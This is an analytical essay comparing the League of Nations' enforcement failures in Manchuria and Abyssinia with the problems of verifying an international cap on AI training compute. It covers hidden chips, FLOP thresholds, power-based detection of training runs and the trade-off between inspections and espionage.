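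On the other hand, the smugglers were mostly businesses that had to find customers, which is partly how journalists found them. A state project would have one customer and a security service to protect it. Smuggling is also easier to uncover than to stop. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. Late discovery is still useful to a prosecutor, but an enforcer who learned of a forbidden training run a year later would find the model finished.

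### How much could China hide?

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit organisation. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal called *Plan A*, in which the United States and China jointly supervise AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power before such a deal began.

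The estimate assumes that China prepares competently for a year beforehand and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It also assumes a high standard of proof. The forecasters asked how much China could take "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might strongly suspect a diversion of a size well within the estimated range. The estimate covers only the first day of the deal, and China would still have to keep the chips running in secret afterwards. Members of the team had different intuitions about all this and say they remain very uncertain.

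Some summaries give a different number, 1.5%. *Introducing Plan A*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the forecasters expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips and treats the rest as what China might hide. The 1.5% figure looks like the top of the supplement's range, 1.4%, rounded up. If so, it is close to a worst case rather than the central estimate.

The essay then makes a larger change by applying the 98.5% figure for all existing chips to China's alone. It says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in monitored sites. But the supplement's range is a share of the world's computing power, and China had only about 9% of that at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's smuggling figures. If China still had 9% when the deal began, 1.4% of the world total would be about 15% of China's computing power, and the United States could account for only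 about 85% of it.

A state could hide a large amount of compute in absolute terms. The forecasters' median is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for detection, which is 0.75% of the roughly 200 million H100e that the scenario assumes will exist worldwide at the start of 2029. The scenario's covert-project branch assumes a smaller project of about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total, which is in the lower part of the range. The forecasters think a project of that size would advance slowly and would very likely be discovered, though they are less sure of discovery without new tools such as reliable lie detectors.

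However, 0.25% is very large relative to the strictest cap. Half a million H100s at full theoretical speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. They would also draw around 500 megawatts if they used as much power as the original H100. That would be hard to conceal on one site, but newer chips need less power for the same computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so three years of improvement would cut the demand to about 120 megawatts.

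Both forecasts concern Chinese cheating, but China would have the same worry about the United States. In the ownership figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, owners outside China hold three times as many untraced chips as owners inside it. Not all of the chips outside China are American-owned, but Chinese inspectors would have the larger pool to search.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

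The AI systems a country releases are already a poor guide to its progress. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A foreign analyst who judged the companies by their products would have underestimated them, even though neither was breaking a treaty or had a state's help in keeping secrets. A covert project need not release any products.

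The use of a secret model could reveal its existence, for instance through a run of surprising scientific results or new weapons. Baker and colleagues warn that such effects might appear only after the model had done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. If the owner used the model only to speed up its own AI research, it might produce no visible effects for a long time. Inspectors could also check declared laboratories for models that had improved more than their recorded training could explain, since these might have had help from elsewhere. This would catch a covert project only if it shared its results with a declared one.

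### False alarms

Investigators would thus have to work mostly from indirect signs, and even good tests produce many false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose intelligence agencies list 10,000 suspected sites, of which 100, or 1%, contain a forbidden project. A test that catches 90% of those sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 sites with a project and 495 without one. Only 90 of the 585 flagged sites, or about 15%, would contain a project, and the test would miss ten of the real projects.

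The assumed rate of 1% may well be too high. If one covert project were hidden among 1,000 large data centres, the same test would be right about a flagged site less than 2% of the time.

A second test of the same quality would raise the 15% to about 77%, but it would also miss nine more of the guilty sites. The second test has to be independent of the first. An aerial photograph adds little to a satellite image, because a disguise that works against one would probably work against the other. A report from an employee adds much more, since it does not depend on how the site looks from above.

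If a site had a 15% chance of hosting a forbidden project, the verifiers would have to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification. If doubts remain, the verifiers would move on to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive inspection, which has its own drawbacks. In an extreme case, they could demand that the suspected country switch off its declared computing clusters while they investigate. That would be very expensive for an innocent country, and it would not stop a project running on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, to discourage a state from cheating through a series of small, ambiguous violations.

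False accusations would strain an agreement between two rivals. Five out of six American accusations based on the first test would be wrong, and Chinese officials could soon respond to each new accusation by citing the earlier errors. If 1% of sites were guilty, investigators would need a test that wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent site in 2,000 to be 95% sure, after one test, that a flagged site was guilty.

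Parties to an AI agreement could spend months arguing about whether a building contained any AI chips. When Italy invaded Abyssinia, the League's members did not have to consider how often their evidence might be wrong, because an army crossing a frontier can't be mistaken for innocent activity. Even in the dispute over Manchuria, everyone accepted that Japanese soldiers were occupying Mukden.

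## At what moment would AI training become a breach?

Investigators who found a hidden data centre would still have to show that its owner had broken a rule. This was easy to show in October 1935, because Italian troops had crossed a river into Ethiopia. A training run crosses no border, so the negotiators of the reference agreement would have to define a breach. They could define it as doing a banned kind of research, using an undeclared site, exceeding a total number of FLOP or developing a dangerous capability.

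A violator would cross these lines at different times. It would work out a method, then gather the chips, then run the computation, and only then have a model that anyone could test. An early line gives other governments more time to respond, but it forbids acts that are further from any harm.

### The lines in the MIRI draft and the EU AI Act

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets several compute thresholds. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the parties may approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that already exist when the agreement starts have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100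 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people using the published models, but they could try to stop anyone improving them much.

The site rule applies before any training starts. A party that keeps more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared facility breaches the agreement even if it never switches them on. Broken chips count toward the limit until inspectors certify their destruction.

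The draft also bans research that would advance frontier AI, and it allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a deal centred on a research ban. China would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, and the United States would open China's access to chips. A research ban applies earliest but is the hardest to police. The innovations that Scher describes as needing fewer than eight H100s took about 10²¹ FLOP or less, and the MIRI draft requires no monitoring below 10²² FLOP.

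The European Union's AI Act also sets a numerical threshold, but crossing it is legal. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties. It can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

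The United States once required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has revoked that order, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. The MIRI ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold for extra duties in Europe and a hundredth of the former US reporting threshold.

### How quickly a run reaches the line

A site with 100,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, it reaches 10²⁴ operations in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. The table repeats the calculation for other site sizes and operation totals. Its largest site is the size of the covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario.

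| H100s at 40% use | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

The League worked more slowly than this in both crises. Its Council took four days to find that Italy had broken the Covenant, long enough for a site with 100,000 chips to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Lytton Commission took 132 days to reach Manchuria, and in that time the same site could have performed more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

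Most of the warning therefore has to come before the run. Under the MIRI draft, parties must announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and update their register of large clusters at least every 90 days. The companion draft in *If Anyone Builds It* gives the international agency 30 days to examine a proposed run, which it can extend. European law gives less warning. Under *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers should give notice within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. A developer that waited until two weeks after crossing 10²⁵ FLOP could have performed almost another 5 × 10²⁵ on 100,000 chips. The recital's premise is that developers will know earlier, because they have to allocate the chips in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific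 Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose requiring notice when the developer commits those resources.

Unlike the Covenant, these rules make preparation punishable. Italy sent troopships through the Suez Canal for months before it did anything that could trigger sanctions under Article 16. A government that secretly collected chips for a forbidden training run would be in breach before the run began, and it might need months to collect and install them.

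A state that already had a large declared data centre could skip the preparation, expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Arms controllers call this "breakout". Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that their draft agreement leaves little time to stop a breakout, because it lets parties keep their chips. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI. Finke recommends that a party give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, roughly as long as the fastest data-centre build, but a government planning a breakout would be unlikely to give notice.

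A low cap provides some warning even after the run has begun. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips would pass the MIRI cap after 1% of the work, and for the next four weeks the run would be illegal but not yet dangerous. A cap of 10²⁶ would provide no such interval. The interval is useful only if inspectors can tell that the chips are training a model.

### Why the number ages

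A cap limits the computation that goes into a model, but governments care about what the model can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold every year, which is at the low end of the estimates from 3 to 60 that Barnett (2026) cites in *The Closing Window*. At that rate, in a little over four years it would take 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today. At the fastest rate, this would happen in less than 14 months. A training run that now occupies 100,000 chips for a month would then need 1,000 chips for the same time, and these would fit in a building with a hospital's cooling plant.

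Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make a cap obsolete before anyone had proposed a new one.

All these rates come from years when AI research was legal. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The cap would then become outdated considerably more slowly, unless AI systems were by then doing the work of the missing researchers.

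Developers can also improve a model's results without further training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustrative example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, the MIRI cap, in a model given enough computation at the time of use. The draft counts only computation that changes a model's weights, so the extra reasoning would be lawful. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of such reasoning might need so many chips that only large, already monitored sites could supply them.

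Additional training after the main run has become important, and it is easier to cover because the draft counts it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI used less computation for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but got a better model through the later stages. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models that had not gone through those stages did nearly as well on tests of knowledge as models that had, but far worse on mathematics and on following instructions. A cap that covered only the first stage would miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

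Distillation is another way around a cap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the stronger model's training counting towards the small model's total. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the developments undermining the European threshold. Under the MIRI draft, developers could still distil from published models that already exceed the cap. Inspectors could keep distillation off the list of approved methods, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

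Repeatedly lowering the cap would help, but either the United States or China could keep an outdated cap in force. The head of the draft's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of the Executive Council, where both countries have a veto. If the cap kept falling, it would also eventually cover ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

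The European Commission's record on updating its threshold is discouraging, especially since it did not need a rival power's consent to act. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The official text of late July still gives 10²⁵. The outdated European threshold catches too many models for a rule aimed at the most advanced ones, whereas an outdated threshold in a ban would let dangerous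 models through.

### Banning the outcome instead

Governments could try to avoid these difficulties by banning the dangerous AI itself. The MIRI draft does this in principle by prohibiting superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to definitions of this kind because, if extinction is what proves the breach, no court will be left to hear the case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) The essay argues that the law should instead punish the risky step, as American export law punishes supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Nuclear controls likewise use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

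A definition based on what an AI *could* do avoids the worst part of this objection, since a breach could occur before any disaster. But proving that a system could destroy humanity might be almost as hard, and the accused government would certainly dispute the proof.

Vague rules are common in law, and *What could a policy banning AGI look like* discusses whether a vague definition would be a problem. In reply, a lawyer argues that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AI. The League's experience supports this view, because the vague phrase "resort to war" gave governments a loophole when Japan invaded Manchuria.

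However, the essay's author would rather ban specific abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help or to deceive systematically, than cap FLOPs. The author expects companies' lawyers to find ways round a cap, as multinationals do with tax. Some tax authorities punish schemes that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. A treaty body could have similar discretion, though Washington and Beijing would each have to trust it not to favour the other.

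Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. Capabilities can only be tested once a model exists, which is too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from making it. Testing at that stage may be soon enough for a law about selling AI, and another study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from a range of standard tests.

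Inspectors can at least check a numerical limit on training compute. They can estimate a run's maximum size in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the time available. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit in 1974, when they set a cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. The MIRI draft also specifies how to count operations on numbers of different precision, so that a developer cannot reduce the total by changing the number format.

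The estimate would still be rough. If inspectors knew only that a site had achieved between 20% and 60% of its full speed, their estimate could be off by a factor of three. They could easily tell that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP had broken a 10²⁴ cap, but they might argue for months about whether a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP had.

### The last useful moment to act

Conquered land can be recovered. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italian army out of Ethiopia in 1941, and China regained Manchuria after Japan's defeat in 1945. Both recoveries took a world war, and nobody could restore the lives lost. But League members that failed to act in the first week of an invasion could still have put pressure on the occupier months or years later.

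Nobody can recall copied weights with the same confidence because, as Barnett argues, an owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He considers weak enforcement and a refusal to admit inspectors reversible, so governments can correct those failures if they act before such a model exists.

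Enforcers can stop a training run before it produces anything dangerous. The League's sanctions applied only once a member had gone to war and people were already dying, whereas parties to an AI agreement could act while the violator had only an unfinished model. Under the MIRI draft, a party that discovers a run above the cap must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.

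A halt achieves more the earlier it comes. After one day, a site with 100,000 H100s would have used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. That model was near the state of the art in August 2025, and anyone can download it. With similar methods, a run halted after one day would have added little to what was already public. After 20 days, the site would have done more than two-thirds of the computation for a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and the unfinished version might be nearly as useful as the complete one.

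Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they don't lose the whole run if a fault occurs. A government could obey an order to stop, keep the latest checkpoint, and resume training from it later in another building. Inspectors would need to secure the checkpoints as well as switch off the chips, and they would face Barnett's problem again because they could not be sure they had found every copy.

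## Can forbidden AI work be told apart from permitted work?

The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, so inspectors inside a data centre would still have to find out what the machines were doing. Experiments published in autumn 2026 suggest that electrical measurements can reveal training quite reliably. It is harder to check the size and method of a training run without also learning things the inspected government has good reason to hide.

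### Silos, fermenters and server halls

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, and concluded that two properties affect whether governments can agree to limit them. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners put it and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

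Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities because they are large, fixed and have no civilian use. Long-range rockets also had few uses beyond carrying warheads and launching spacecraft. Missiles were harder to monitor in the early 1960s, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed after Moscow rejected inspections. By the 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the superpowers agreed on limits without sending inspectors.

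Biotechnology is at the other end of both scales. Daley, an AI specialist at Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The factory around it may also be full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing body of inspectors. Daley adds that disputes over export controls and defensive research, as well as the technology, helped defeat the plan to create one.

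A large AI computing site is easy to tell from most other buildings from outside because of the power and cooling its thousands of chips use. But permitted and forbidden work look much the same inside the site, since both consist of arithmetic on identical chips. Civilian and military uses are also highly integrated, and probably becoming more so. One cluster may serve medical researchers, paying customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

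| Technology | Can outsiders recognise the forbidden use? | How widely used? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Yes, by satellite | Narrowly | Limits without inspectors |
| Battleships, 1920s | Yes, in the shipyard | Ships in general, very widely | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Not reliably | Narrowly | Limits with inspectors |
| Biotechnology | Rarely | Very widely | A ban without inspectors |
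| Large AI computing sites | They can find the site but not see the work | Widely | Nothing yet |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall, like biotechnology, into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. They had in mind military AI, which inspectors could tell from civilian AI only by examining the software. The reference agreement would cap training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to make that distinction. This makes a breach easier to tell from permitted work, but inspections could still expose other secrets in the building.

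### What a meter can see

The power a chip draws varies with the work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a probe to make 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Using them, a classifier could distinguish training from inference (the everyday running of a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Some attempts to disguise the work reduced the classifier's accuracy.

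An alternative is to record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this on one chip with a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including deliberately disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it needs complete and genuine recordings of the permitted work, and tampering with them can disable its detection without setting off an alarm.

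At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large forbidden run would set off thousands of alarms at the same time.

A meter on the whole site would be simpler. Chips that train a model together compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, so the site's power demand rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Each test used five minutes of readings, so a site doing no training would trigger about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught at least 87%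 of runs that used the most effective disguise found. In small-scale tests, that disguise also raised the computation needed by 93–267%.

These results are encouraging, but nobody knows yet how well they carry over to a real site. Kimpson and his co-authors had no measurements from a large facility, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off their detector. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than ordinary training, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does in everyday use.

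A meter also cannot show whether the training is lawful, which under the MIRI draft depends on the run's size and method. Inspectors could estimate the size from the number of chips and how long they ran, but to check the method, a person or an automated tool has to examine the code.

### Enough to reassure, too little to expose

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why inspections are so hard to agree on. In the model, one state might arm in secret and another might inspect it. In each round, the inspecting state either acts, for example by attacking or arming itself, or offers a settlement of their disputes. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still arm in secret.

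Without an agreement it does arm, because new weapons would win it better terms, and the inspecting state may respond with an arms race or a war. An agreement would save both sides those costs. It can last only if the state that is tempted to cheat expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

As an illustration, suppose the agreement saves S = 1, and the cheat would be G = 5 better off with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished. Each attempt costs k = 0.1 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.2, and the next round is discounted by a factor of δ = 0.9. The probability τ that monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt then has to be at least 86%.

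Spies and satellites may be enough to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Battleships took years to build, mostly in open yards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not use inspectors. If outside monitoring is too weak, the state can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could admit as many inspectors as needed.

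Real inspectors also learn other things, which improve their own government's prospects in a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, that government would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the agreement. In the illustration, suppose that before any inspections the inspecting state could expect 5 units from a conflict and the other state 4. The agreement fails if inspections raise the inspecting state's expected 5 units to more than about 5.1.

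In Coe and Vaynman's model, no agreement is possible if outside monitoring cannot deter cheating and the least intrusive inspections that could deter it would expose too much. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but AI inspectors would have to expect some. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make agreement harder, because a state might be punished even though it had complied.

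In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed inspections of these places, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A government that closed a data centre to inspectors because its intelligence agency worked there would look just as guilty.

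The superpowers found a way round the problem in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor at a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a separate radiation detector that let inspectors tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors of AI work need a similar device, one that shows whether the work is forbidden without revealing anything else about it.

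### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments should make this easier, but Daley argues that they can also make it harder, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run can spot other things too. A rival could use a series of harmless-looking compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems will extract from data the rival has stored.

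A country that fears spying hands over less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Each improvement in analysis can start the cycle again. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

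His example of how governments set the standard of proof comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. If, say, 100 tremors a year were ambiguous, three inspections would check 3% of them and seven would check 7%, and no instrument could show which was enough. The two sides also disagreed on other points, but the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

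A cap on training runs would invite the same kind of argument. Opponents could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and some of their objections would be sound.

Daley's feedback loop is plausible, but he gives no case in which a better instrument prevented an agreement, and during the Cold War better instruments sometimes helped make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first limits on long-range missiles possible in the 1970s. The INF sensor helped because it made compliance easier to see without exposing much else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis makes cheating easier to catch but also makes each inspection more revealing, and an agreement becomes more likely only if the first effect is larger. General-purpose AI analysis could well increase both effects.

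Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Instruments should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they recorded. He thinks no one has yet proven that this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state.

### Checking without reading

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers can spread training across small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

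Their main design starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but any change to the file would produce a different code. While a data centre is running, its equipment issues codes for the programs, data and model weights in use. Later the operator sends the files themselves, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, test whether the work obeyed the rules and release only the result, so no foreign inspector reads the files.

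The codes could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think that focused work might produce equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but that new features inside chips would take years to spread. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have since specified a device that would record codes for everything entering or leaving a cluster. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it much harder to get a finished model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop a forbidden run.

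Baker and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They think states could "eventually" verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent kinds of check. But they expect a determined state could evade the checks based on chips, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary visits could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

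The cap in the MIRI draft may also be too low for these methods to enforce. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, nine times the cap. Smaller violations could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall under the cap in five years. Unless an early ban on research slowed this progress, governments could finish building the verification system and find that it was designed to detect runs much larger than a dangerous model needed.

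Even with a perfect design, both governments would have to trust the neutral data centre. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party solves the problem only if neither side can penetrate it, and the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for such a centre as future work. This is probably the hardest part, because the centre's computers would handle both countries' most valuable files.

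### What Lytton's inspectors could have given away

The Lytton Commission did not face this difficulty, because Japan could let five foreigners investigate without showing them its codes, war plans or ship designs. The commissioners needed to know what had happened on the railway, whose soldiers held the cities and who was really running Manchukuo. Japanese officers still restricted their movements, but the officers had more to fear from the commission's conclusions than from the loss of military secrets.

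Governments in the 1930s did face this problem when they discussed limiting their own arms. In 1932, the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Aircraft were especially difficult because factories could switch quickly from civil to military models, and Germany used this overlap to disguise its new air force. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the great powers limited their battleships between the wars but never their armies or air forces.

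The Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal Britain's shortage of war material. AI inspections could give away more, because a rival whose inspectors copied a model's weights would have the model, while a rival that learned of Britain's shortage would still have had to build up its own war material. A single leak of weights could wipe out the seven-month lead that Finke attributes to American models. China would have its own reasons to refuse inspections, since its data centres may also serve the army and the security services.

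## Who brings the complaint when no one has been invaded?

China and Abyssinia brought their own complaints to the League. A breach of the reference agreement would probably have no victim at first, so the complaint would most likely come from the offender's chief rival, which would be watching most closely. The rival would gain from the accusation, and much of its proof would be intelligence it did not want to reveal. Any other party could also complain, but most would have reasons to leave it to someone else.

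### What a victim did for the League

Under Article 11 of the Covenant, a member could call a Council meeting even over a conflict that did not affect it. Britain used this right in 1920 over the quarrel between Sweden and Finland about the Åland Islands. But over Manchuria and Abyssinia, the country in danger made the appeal itself. China appealed three days after the Mukden explosion, on the advice of the diplomat Wellington Koo, according to *The League of Nations starts its “conciliation machinery”*, an online history of the dispute. Abyssinia first wrote to the League on 14 December 1934, nine days after the clash at Walwal, and made its formal appeal about three weeks later.

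Both governments also supplied evidence. China's adviser to the Lytton inquiry submitted 385 pages of documents, Myrup notes. They include a telegram from General Ma Chan-san, who had defended Tsitsihar, a city most of the investigators never reached. When Japan's foreign minister defended the occupation in August 1932, his Chinese counterpart replied within days that Manchuria's economy had never been in a worse state. Abyssinia asked the Council to send neutral observers and cited Italian officials' statements as proof that Italy meant to attack.

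The best-known appeal came after the war was lost, when Abyssinia's exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, addressed the League Assembly in Geneva on 30 June 1936. No head of state had done so before. Haile Selassie (1936), in *Appeal to the League of Nations*, said he came because his delegates "had not been witnesses" and he had been one. He described Italian aircraft flying in groups of up to eighteen and spraying mustard gas over soldiers, children, cattle and rivers. He said fifty-two governments had assured him the previous October that the aggressor would not win, yet had refused him loans to buy arms. He asked whether a signature on a treaty counted only where the signatory had a "personal, direct and immediate interest".

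He was not a neutral witness. He told the Assembly that the Walwal arbitrators had cleared Abyssinia of responsibility, but did not mention that they had cleared Italy as well. Every delegate already knew his main charge, that League members had condemned the invasion and then failed to stop it. *God Will Remember*, a newspaper report from Geneva, describes the delegates as "visibly embarrassed". Fifteen days after his speech, League members lifted the sanctions.

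### Eleven million votes

Public opinion in Britain was strongly on the League's side. Between November 1934 and June 1935 the League of Nations Union, a British campaign group, held an unofficial national vote known as the Peace Ballot. Half a million volunteers collected the forms from people's homes. According to The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, about 11.5 million people voted out of a possible 30 million.

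The fifth question asked whether other countries should combine to stop a nation that "insists on attacking another" by economic and other non-military measures. It also asked whether they should use military measures if necessary. *The Peace Ballot*, the campaign's official history, reports that when 11.1 million forms were in, 94% of those who answered yes or no supported economic measures and 74% supported military ones.

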